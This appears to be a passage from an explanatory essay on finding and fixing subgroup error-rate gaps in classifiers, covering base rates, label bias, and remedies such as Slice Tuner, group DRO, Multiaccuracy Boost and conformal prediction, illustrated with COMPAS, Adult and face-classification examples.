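Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap among managers arises because the features explain men's salaries better than women's. In the formula's terms, this is a difference in noise. They add that dividing managers into finer categories could help.

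The most direct test of this explanation is to add a feature such as the type of management job, retrain the classifier and see whether it misses fewer women. An auditor could also measure, for each sex separately, how well the classifier's scores separate high-earning managers from low-earning ones. A learning curve for managers alone would show whether the gap is still shrinking as training data is added, and a more flexible model would show whether the gap comes from model bias. Chen and colleagues report none of these tests for managers. Their learning curves and noise estimates cover the whole population, so the explanation remains a guess.

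### Cancer patients in intensive care

Chen and colleagues studied a second subgroup in more detail. They used the records of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there. Their model, a logistic regression, added up a weight for each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the clinical notes from each patient's first 48 hours. They compared five self-reported ethnic groups.

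To form clusters, they used a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents. It produced 50 topics and gave each patient's notes a share of every topic, so a patient can belong partly to several clusters. The error rate for group a in topic c is

Σ q(i, c) · e(i) / Σ q(i, c)

where both sums run over the patients in group a, q(i, c) is the share of topic c in patient i's notes, and e(i) is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose a group has two patients. Cancer makes up 60% of one patient's notes and 20% of the other's, and the model is wrong only about the first. The group's error rate for the cancer topic is then 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

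The table shows three of the topics where error rates differed most between the groups. I named each one after its most typical words.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 2,327 | 832 | 18,377 | 3,761 |
| Died in hospital | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Error rate, cancer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Error rate, lymphoma | 34.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% | 26.0% | 30.2% |
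| Error rate, arteries | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "other" group. The order was very different for lymphoma, where Hispanic patients had the highest rate. Some of this variation may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for individual topics, and the smaller groups have little data on each topic. If the cancer topic made up an average share of Hispanic patients' notes, it would be equivalent to about 17 patients, and the standard error of their error rate could be as high as 8 percentage points.

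Death rates may explain another part of the inequality. Most patients survived, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would have an error rate equal to the death rate. Across all topics, the "other" group had both the highest death rate and the highest error rate, and Hispanic patients had the lowest of both. But death rates can't explain everything, because Black and Hispanic patients died at about the same rate yet had very different error rates overall. The death rates of the five groups within the cancer topic would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

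They did plot a learning curve for the cancer patients, again averaging over 50 trials. More training data did not reliably reduce the error for every group, so they recommend collecting new features instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history.

The curve supports only the first half of that conclusion. A flat curve is good evidence against variance as the main cause, but it could result from either model bias or noise. Logistic regression on word counts ignores word order and context, so it treats "no sign of metastatic cancer" much like its opposite. A model that reads whole sentences might do better with the same notes. Trying one would have taken less work than collecting laboratory results, and if it had done no better, the case for new features would have been stronger.

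### What happens when base rates differ

A gap can also appear when the features are equally informative for both groups and the classifier is well calibrated for each, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the people in each group who score 80% turn out to be positive. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives every manager a score of 80% or 20%, is perfectly calibrated for both sexes, and labels everyone with the higher score a high earner.

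| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Managers with a score of 80% | 60 | 20 |
| Managers with a score of 20% | 40 | 80 |
| Truly high earners | 48 + 8 = 56 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| False negative rate | 8/56 = 14% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 12/44 = 27% | 4/68 = 6% |

The classifier misses half of the high-earning women but only a seventh of the high-earning men. The whole difference comes from the base rates of high earners, which are 56% for men and 32% for women. High earners in the group with the lower base rate more often have recorded features that resemble those of low earners.

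Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a formula that makes this unavoidable for most classifiers:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Positive predictive value is the share of people labeled positive who really are positive. If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

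In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of those labeled high-risk reoffend, and 40% of those who reoffend are labeled low-risk. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The same arithmetic applies within any subgroup, so other things being equal, we should expect wider gaps in false positive rates where base rates differ more.

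### Could base rates explain the managers?

In the Adult dataset, the base rates for men and women differ more among managers than among everyone else. If women are a third of managers, the published figures imply that about 60% of male managers and 23% of female managers are high earners. In other occupations, the rates are 26% for men and 9% for women.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap this could produce. It assumes that the features combine into one signal of income, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width for high and low earners, and that the distance between the two distributions is the same for women and men. It also assumes that the classifier is well calibrated and uses a 50% cut-off. If the classifier misses 15.7% of high-earning men in management, as Chen and colleagues found, it should miss about 53% of high-earning women in management. If women are only a quarter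 of managers, the base rates are closer together and the figure falls to about 33%. Chen and colleagues measured 41.2%, near the middle of this range.

The gap among managers is therefore about what we would expect if the features were equally informative for both sexes, so the gap alone is no evidence that they explain women's pay less well. The calculation is too crude, however, to rule out a moderate difference.

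For other occupations, the same calculation predicts that the classifier would miss about 76% of high-earning women, but the measured rate was only 54.3%. So the puzzle in Adult may be why the gap is so narrow outside management.

### Searches that react to base rates

A search for unequal error rates will find subgroups where the base rates differ, even if nothing is wrong with the classifier. Boxer and colleagues showed this with Conditional Bias Scan. In simulated data, they raised the true and predicted risks by the same amount for one subgroup of the protected group, which kept the predictions well calibrated. A shift of 0.5 on their scale raises a risk of 50% to 62%.

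The versions of the scan that compare error rates detected the altered subgroup when its risk went up. A version that compares the outcomes of people with the same score did not, and neither did the two rival methods tested. A similar version, which compares people with the same yes-or-no label, detected the subgroup only when its risk fell sharply.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a gap by comparing the results of error-rate scans with those of scans that compare outcomes. In the real COMPAS data, the error-rate scans found a disparity among Black men that the outcome scans did not. We would expect this pattern from a difference in base rates.

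The results for age were more mixed. Defendants under 25 reoffended more often than older ones (56% against 46%), and that difference alone would produce a gap in false positive rates. But Boxer and colleagues found that older men with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and the same scores. The tool therefore overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's, which unequal base rates don't explain.

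### Is a gap from base rates unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in error rates between groups is a poor sign of unfairness. In their view, a fair procedure estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates depend on how many people in a group have risks far above or below the cut-off, so the rates differ between groups even when everyone near the cut-off gets equal treatment. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

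The paper illustrates the harm of forcing the rates to be equal with estimates of violent reoffending among COMPAS defendants. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to raise the cut-off to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its argument.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a risk of 20% and release a Black defendant with a risk of 28%. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, the change could leave both groups worse off.

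Corbett-Davies and Goel also reject the idea that a higher false positive rate for a group means worse information about it. Their model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants. Discarding information lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants, but it equaled the rate for white defendants only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random.

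On the other side, Chouldechova shows what the gap means for people who would not have reoffended. If a high-risk label leads to the maximum penalty and a low-risk label to the minimum, the average difference in penalty between innocent members of the two groups is

(maximum − minimum) · (FPR₀ − FPR₁)

With penalties of zero and 12 months, and the false positive rates of 42% and 26% from the earlier example, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. Equal calibration does not reduce this gap. Chouldechova therefore suggests that it may sometimes be better to equalise the error rates and let predictive values differ.

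Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a middle position. Hellman argues that whether a score means the same thing for both groups matters to what a court should believe about a person, but that fairness mostly concerns how the court acts. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which shows how a procedure trades one kind of mistake against the other. In the table of invented managers, the ratio is 12 to 8 for men and 4 to 16 for women. Hellman does not consider unequal ratios unfair in themselves, but sees them as a good reason to suspect unfairness.

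I think Hellman has the most useful answer for someone auditing subgroups. A gap in error rates does not prove that a classifier is faulty, as Corbett-Davies and Goel rightly argue, but their defence of a single cut-off assumes that the scores are as accurate as they could reasonably be. In a newly found subgroup, usually nobody has checked this. They warn that a bank could hide discrimination by scoring applicants only on their neighbourhood, because such scores could be well calibrated and still ignore the income and credit history of creditworthy minority applicants. A wide gap in a subgroup is therefore a reason to check whether better information exists. More accurate predictions would also reduce the harm that Chouldechova describes, without holding anyone to a different standard.

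### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as true. For reoffending, the record shows only whether police caught the person. According to national figures cited by Chouldechova, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend.

If police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded error rates can differ between groups even when the actual rates are equal. Suppose groups 0 and 1 each have 100 people, of whom 50 reoffend. In both groups, a classifier labels 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others high-risk, so the actual false positive rate is 20% in each. Police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group 0 and 40% in group 1, regardless of the classifier's label. Reoffenders who aren't caught are recorded as non-reoffenders, so those labeled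 high-risk count as false positives. The recorded false positive rate is therefore about 27% in group 0 and 35% in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as not reoffending | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| Of these, labeled high-risk | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 18 = 28 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 27% | 35% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The classifier appears to treat group 1 worse because more of that group's "false positives" are offenders whom police never caught. It is just as easy to overlook worse treatment that is real. A classifier trained on arrest records will tend to overstate the risk of a heavily policed group, and the same records will make its false positive rate for that group look lower than it is.

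Label quality can vary between subgroups as well as between protected groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use, and that researchers consider arrests for violence more reliable. A racial gap that appears among people charged with drug offences but not among those charged with violence may therefore come from policing. More data of the same kind would not help. Neither would the decomposition into noise, model bias and variance, because it treats the recorded labels as correct. Chen and colleagues exclude biased labels from the scope of their work.

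### Differences that remain inside a cluster

Women and men in management may still differ in age, hours and type of employer, and each of these differences can produce a gap.

Adjusting for such differences often shrinks a gap without removing it. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. A gap remained when Chouldechova compared only people with similar numbers of prior offences, including those charged with the least serious crimes.

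The weighted comparison that Pfohl and colleagues recommend is a more general check. For women managers, it would work like this:

1. Estimate, from features such as age and hours, the probability that each manager is a woman.
2. Give every manager a weight in proportion to that probability, so that the weighted managers resemble the women in those features.
3. Calculate the classifier's error rate for the weighted managers and subtract it from the error rate for women.

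If the difference is close to zero, the features account for the gap between women and managers as a whole. Otherwise, something besides those features differs for women.

When the check was run on US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance at predicting income, but less of it at predicting who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity as an input to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same features had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

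COMPAS has a similar problem with sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A man and a woman with the same record can thus have different risks, and a model that does not use sex will overstate the risk for women.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighting check cannot show why a classifier does badly on certain people. Suppose a classifier is poor at recognising high earners who work short hours, and more women than men in management work short hours. The weighted managers will then have the same high error rate as the women, and the difference will be close to zero. The check would correctly trace the gap to working hours, but it could not show whether pay is harder to predict for people who work short hours or whether the classifier fits them badly. To find out, an auditor would have to try a better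 model or more data on those people.

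## What should be done about a subgroup once it is found?

The right remedy depends on why the gap exists. If a classifier misses high-earning women managers because the data doesn't record what kind of manager they are, collecting ten times as many records with the same fields won't help. Chen and colleagues match a remedy to each of their three sources of error. The last two rows of the table cover problems outside their formula.

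| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The gap shrinks as the training set grows | More samples from the subgroup |
| Model bias | A more flexible model has a smaller gap on the same data | The more flexible model |
| Noise | Neither more data nor a better model helps | New features |
| Wrong labels | The gap changes when someone rechecks the recorded outcomes | Corrected labels |
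| The decision process | The gap appears or widens after the classifier has made its predictions | New rules for the people who use it |

It makes sense to test the easiest remedies first. An auditor can try another type of model or plot a learning curve with data already in hand, while collecting a new feature may require contacting thousands of people.

Checking the labels means finding the true label for each case in a random sample from each protected group. The last row describes DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency. Most of the disparity there came from choices made by staff, so a better risk score would not have removed it.

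When Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each protected group in preliminary tests, the error rates of both groups rose because each classifier had less data to learn from.

### What more data would be worth

Before paying for new samples, an auditor can estimate how much they would help by fitting a learning curve to the subgroup's error rate. Suppose the false negative rate for women managers follows the curve 2/√n + 0.20, where n is the number of women managers in the training data.

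| Women managers in the training data | False negative rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40% |
| 400 | 30% |
| 1,600 | 25% |
| 6,400 | 22.5% |

Adding 1,200 records to the present 400 would reduce the error rate for women by 5 percentage points, and adding 4,800 more would reduce it by only another 2.5. If the rate for men stays at 20%, the first 1,200 would halve the gap. If the women's rate levelled off at 30% instead of 20% as records were added, no amount of data would close the gap. Because this final level is so hard to estimate, a forecast for twice the present data is much safer than one for unlimited data.

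An auditor cannot plot a learning curve for a new feature until somebody has recorded it. Chen and colleagues advise estimating the feature's usefulness before collecting a large sample. For instance, an auditor could ask a few hundred managers what kind of management they do, then train the classifier on those people's data with and without the answer. A pilot of that size would detect the benefit only if it were large. Chen and colleagues did not try any of the new features they recommend, so there is less evidence for the remedy for noise than for the remedy for variance.

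### The book-review experiment

Their best evidence for adding samples comes from the Goodreads reviews, where the squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. They kept 1,939 reviews of men's books in the training data and raised the number for women's books in steps from about 190 to 1,939, training a linear regression at each step. The error for women's books fell far below both the original 0.358 and the error for men's books.

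This shows that the model learned to rate women's books better as it was trained on more reviews of them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of collecting new reviews, because every review came from the existing dataset. The original training set held about 1,939 reviews of women's books and roughly 8,700 of men's, so the last step used no more reviews of women's books than before and less than a quarter of the reviews of men's. The improvement on 0.358, which was the figure for a random forest, must therefore come from the new balance between the two groups or from the change of model.

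The gap also reversed, so the two errors must have been equal somewhere between 190 and 1,939 reviews. An auditor who wanted equal errors would have stopped there.

### Deciding which data to buy

With several weak subgroups and a limited budget, the auditor has to decide how much data to buy for each. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, present a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Train the model on samples of different sizes and fit a curve of the form b · n^(−a) to each subgroup's loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most.
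2. Calculate how many new cases to buy for each subgroup to get the best combination of low loss and low unfairness within the budget. Unfairness is the average difference between a subgroup's loss and the loss for everyone.
3. Buy part of the data.
4. Fit the curves again and repeat until the money runs out.

The tool can account for data costing more to collect for some groups than for others. Tae and Whang paid online workers 4 cents for each face photo they found. Workers took an average of 68 seconds to find a photo of a Black man and 105 seconds to find one of an Indian woman, so Tae and Whang set the cost of the second at 1.5 times that of the first.

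Slice Tuner was compared with buying the same amount of data for every subgroup. In both datasets below, the subgroups were combinations of race and sex. For Adult, the purchases were simulated by starting with a small part of the dataset and adding 300 more people.

| | Before buying | Equal amounts | Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photos: loss | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 |
| Face photos: unfairness | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
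| Adult: loss | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Adult: unfairness | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Slice Tuner did better on every measure, but on Adult it removed less than a tenth of the unfairness. Some of the rest may be impossible to remove, because loss depends on base rates. Few women in Adult are high earners, so even the best possible model using the available features would probably have a lower loss for women than for men.

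The method can help even when the curves are inaccurate, because it depends mainly on which curves are steeper than others. In a test on photos of clothes with only 30 examples per subgroup, the curves were very noisy, yet unfairness fell from 0.317 to 0.259. Acquiring the same amount of data for each subgroup reduced it to 0.302.

Improving fairness can still reduce accuracy. When Tae and Whang raised the weight on fairness from 0 to 10, with a larger budget for the clothing data, unfairness fell from 0.160 to 0.112 but the loss rose from 0.284 to 0.317. Someone auditing local disparities would also need to replace the loss with a false negative rate, and each curve would then be estimated from far fewer people.

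### Training for the worst cluster

A developer who can't collect more data on a weak subgroup can give the existing data more weight in training. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, do this with GEORGE, a method that doesn't require the subgroups to be known in advance. GEORGE trains an ordinary neural network and uses its embeddings to cluster the cases within each true class. It then trains a second network with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst cluster instead of the average loss. Group DRO does this by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever clusters have the highest loss.

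The table shows performance on the worst hidden subgroup. The last column is for group DRO with the true subgroups, which GEORGE has to estimate. The figures for skin lesions are AUC, and the others are accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subgroups known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit below 5? | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Is the person in the photo blond? | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
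| Is a skin lesion malignant? (biopsy cases) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

In a fourth task, telling land birds from water birds, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 63.3% to 76.2%. Across the four tasks, it reduced the worst subgroup's error by 22% on average, compared with 51% when the true subgroups were known.

In a task with photos of blond people, the benefit of giving a cluster extra weight depended on how well the cluster matched the subgroup. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and a classifier trained the ordinary way performed poorly on them. GEORGE found a cluster that contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of it, so most of the extra weight went to other people. With embeddings from a general image model, a cluster was 93% blond men, and accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose to 87.3%. The general embeddings gave worse results than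 the original ones on the other tasks, so they aren't always the better choice.

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that are rare from subgroups that are hard because their members look like another class. Giving a subgroup extra weight can help only if the problem is rarity. The skin lesions seem to be a hard case, since even using the true subgroups brought no improvement. The clusters still showed that the classifier was less reliable for lesions that had needed a biopsy. Sohoni and colleagues suggest a different cut-off for these lesions, because a single cut-off would miss more cancers among them than the hospital intended.

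GEORGE improves performance on the worst cluster but does not look for gaps between protected groups. A developer who knows people's sex could apply the same training method to the gap among managers by defining the groups directly, with high-earning women managers as one of them.

### Correcting a finished model

A company that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it. Multiaccuracy Boost, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, designed for this situation, needs only the classifier's predictions and a fairly small set of people whose true outcomes are known:

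1. For each person, subtract the true outcome (1 or 0) from the predicted probability.
2. Train a simple model, the auditor, to predict these differences from people's features. Do this for everyone, then separately for those the original classifier labeled positive and those it labeled negative.
3. Where the auditor finds that predictions are too high, lower them, and where they are too low, raise them.
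4. Repeat until the auditor can no longer find a pattern above a chosen tolerance.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from face photos. The auditor was given neither race nor gender. They also tried retraining the last two layers of the network on the same data, which requires access to the model's internals. The table shows error rates, and its last two rows come from a second, smaller set of photos.

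| | Original model | After correction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

The correction halved the error for women but more than quadrupled it for men. The first test set had 6,880 photos, 21% of them of women, so the corrected model misclassified about 170 fewer women and 136 more men. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their rates for women and men give a weighted average of 4.9%, so the true improvement was probably only half a percentage point.

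They prove a "do no harm" guarantee for any sufficiently large subgroup that the auditor can recognise:

new error ≤ 3 · old error + 4β

Here β is a margin that shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. The guarantee is weak. Three times the men's original error is 2.1%, so a rise to 3.2% is within the limit even if β is only 0.3 points, and a subgroup with an error of 20% could in theory end up at 60%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice, but the men's error did increase.

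The auditor can also help explain a model's mistakes. In the first round on the second set of photos, the highest-scoring photos all showed women, and the lowest-scoring showed men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring photos showed dark-skinned women. But Boxer and colleagues point out that the method returns a list of people rather than a rule describing them, so it gives limited guidance on whom to collect more data about.

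### A game between an auditor and a learner

Kearns and colleagues build the search for unfair subgroups into the training itself. They treat it as a game between a learner, which tries to make few errors, and an auditor, which tries to find a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. Their practical version works roughly like this:

1. The learner trains a classifier with as few errors as possible.
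2. The auditor searches for the subgroup whose false positive rate differs most from the overall rate, with more weight on large subgroups.
3. The learner trains another classifier, with a higher penalty for false positives in that subgroup if its rate was too high, or a lower one if it was too low.
4. The auditor checks the average of all the classifiers so far, and the two continue in turn.

The final result is a random mixture of the classifiers. On a dataset about crime in American communities, Kearns and colleagues achieved nearly equal false positive rates across all the subgroups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define, with predictions still better than trivial. They prove that the practical version eventually reaches the best fair mixture, but they give no limit on how long it takes. A slower version has a guaranteed limit on the number of steps, provided the auditor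 always finds the worst subgroup.

In practice, the auditor may miss a disparity, as the exact search by Němeček and colleagues showed, and the learner then can't correct it. The method also defines subgroups only by protected attributes, so it would overlook women managers unless somebody added occupation to the list.

A drawback of the random mixture is that two people with identical records can get different labels. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to randomise predictions that doctors use to judge how ill a patient is.

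### Six remedies for face analysis

In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably standard remedies help the worst-performing subgroup. They trained two types of neural network to classify gender in three datasets of face photos. They divided the photos by demographic features and by conditions such as lighting, sharpness and glasses, and found the combination with the lowest accuracy. They then applied a remedy and repeated the audit with the same subgroup definitions.

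Testing six remedies with two networks on three datasets gives 36 results. The table shows how often the worst group's accuracy rose or fell.

| Remedy | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give rare groups more weight | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample rare groups more often | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vary the brightness and sharpness of training photos | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Varied photos and extra sampling | 3 | 1 | 2 |
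| Extra sampling and extra weight | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 10 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that no remedy works consistently. Giving rare groups extra weight looks best, but the evidence is weak. If the remedies did nothing and the results were independent, a split as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about one time in ten. The results also share the same baselines and photos, so they aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further.

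The groups are also small. In one dataset, the worst group's accuracy was 65.91% before any remedy, which most likely means 29 correct photos out of 44. After the most successful remedy, the lowest accuracy was 74.19%, which fits 23 out of 31, so a different group was now the worst. The original group must have had at least 33 correct photos, so it may have improved by only four. Aslam and colleagues trained each model once and don't mention new photos for the second audit, so they can't tell whether an improvement this small came from the remedy or from chance variation in a single training run.

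### Comparing the old and new models

The worst subgroup's gap tends to shrink on new data even if the model is unchanged, so a before-and-after comparison makes any remedy look more effective than it is. The auditor should instead test the old and new models on the same sample of people, using no one whose data was part of the search or training.

In an invented example, the test data contain 100 high-earning women managers and 100 high-earning men managers.

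| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the old model | 40 | 16 |
| Old model missed, new model finds | 20 | 6 |
| Old model found, new model misses | 5 | 6 |
| Missed by the new model | 25 | 16 |

The gap has fallen by 15 points, from 24 to 9. The standard error of this change is about 6 points, because only the people on whom the models disagree affect it. If the auditor had tested the new model on 200 different managers and found the same rates, the standard error would have been about 8 points and the change would not have been significant at the 5% level.

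A gap can also change direction. If women's false negative rate is 10 points higher under the old model and men's is 10 points higher under the new one, the signed gap has moved by 20 points but the disparity is as large as before. To account for this, Chen and colleagues' test finds a change only if the old and new signed gaps differ significantly from each other and their sum also differs significantly from zero.

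Because a remedy may narrow the gap among managers and widen it among nurses, the comparison should cover other subgroups too. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, offer a tree method for this. For each subgroup, it calculates

Δ = (gap under the new model) − (gap under the old model)

with signed gaps. The method tests whether Δ varies with each feature, splits the data on the feature with the strongest evidence and continues within each part. It corrects for the number of tests and finally merges parts whose values of Δ differ too little to matter. It doesn't need to know how either model works.

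The COMPAS risk score looked almost interchangeable with a simple rule that used only the number of prior offences. COMPAS was 66% accurate and the simple rule 64%, and both labeled about 40% of defendants high-risk. Yet they gave different labels to 32% of the 6,150 defendants. The tree identified seven subgroups in which switching from one model to the other changed the racial gap in false positive rates by different amounts. Among young men, the gap was wide under COMPAS and close to zero under the simple rule. Base rates can't explain this difference, because both models were applied to the same people.

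The method can also show how adding features to a model changes its decisions. Chouldechova and G'Sell used the Adult dataset to simulate a lending decision and added race and marital status to a model that already used sex, age, education and type of employer. Among people with no more than a high-school education, the gap between men's and women's approval rates changed by less than one percentage point in every part of the tree. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but the method merged the parts because the changes were too small to matter.

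### Who pays for a smaller gap?

A gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the other group does worse. Readers can use the published figures to tell these cases apart.

| Remedy and comparison | Gap before | Gap after | Worse-off group improved by | Other side worsened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy Boost, women and men | 22.4 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| Retraining, women and men | 22.4 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 1.2 |
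| Group DRO, worst group and everyone | 26.4 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the last row is the largest reduction that Aslam and colleagues report. Nearly a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy overall. Retraining the gender classifier helped women as much as Multiaccuracy Boost did and harmed men half as much, so it was the better choice for anyone with access to the model.

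Some harm to the better-off group may be acceptable if that group had very few errors to begin with and the other group gains much more. But a remedy that equalises the two groups' error rates only by adding errors helps nobody, and the gap alone would not show this. Reports should therefore give each group's error rate before and after the remedy alongside the gap.

### May the remedy use the protected attribute?

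Chouldechova and G'Sell note that the law sometimes prohibits using a sensitive attribute in decisions, but that many fields allow it when it benefits a disadvantaged group. The remedies differ in how much they depend on using such an attribute.

Separate cut-offs for women and men are the most likely to violate a ban on using sex in decisions, because they require each applicant's sex when the decision is made. Weighting women managers more heavily requires it only in the training data. GEORGE and Multiaccuracy Boost don't require it, although the auditor still needs it to check whether the gap has closed. Adding a feature such as the type of management job avoids using sex directly in the decision, but a feature that closely tracks sex could raise the same legal objection.

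An organisation that uses data on ethnicity under the AI Act's exception must delete that data once the bias is gone, so it should finish testing on fresh data before it declares the problem solved.

### When correcting the model is the wrong remedy

Chen and colleagues argue that developers turn to corrections too soon. When noise causes the gap in errors between groups, Chen and colleagues accept the added error of a correction only if the model is already close to the best possible one and developers cannot measure any more variables. Otherwise, they would rather pay for better data than accept worse predictions.

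Kim and colleagues note that, in practice, data on minorities may be scarce for historical and social reasons, and the seller of a model may have little incentive to retrain it. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that collecting more data can have delayed effects and create feedback loops.

A third option, for people whose outcomes the available features can't predict, is to show the uncertainty. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An ordinary conformal method reaches 90% on average but may fall well short for a badly served group. Their method looks for the attribute with the worst-served group and, if the shortfall is significant, recalibrates the sets using only people who share the new person's value of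 that attribute. It repeats the selection for every label the new person might have and combines the results, so the guarantee holds even though the same data are used for both selection and calibration.

For a yes-or-no classifier, a set with both labels means the prediction is uncertain. An employer could then have a person review those managers' actual duties instead of relying on a guess. This does not make the classifier better at recognising high-earning women, and if most of the uncertain cases are women, they will also face most of the delay.

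The case against correction is strongest when an organisation can readily collect better data. Asking managers what type of job they have would be easy and might help both sexes. But the old classifier keeps missing women while the organisation collects the answers. A correction that passes a test on fresh data can reduce the harm in the meantime.
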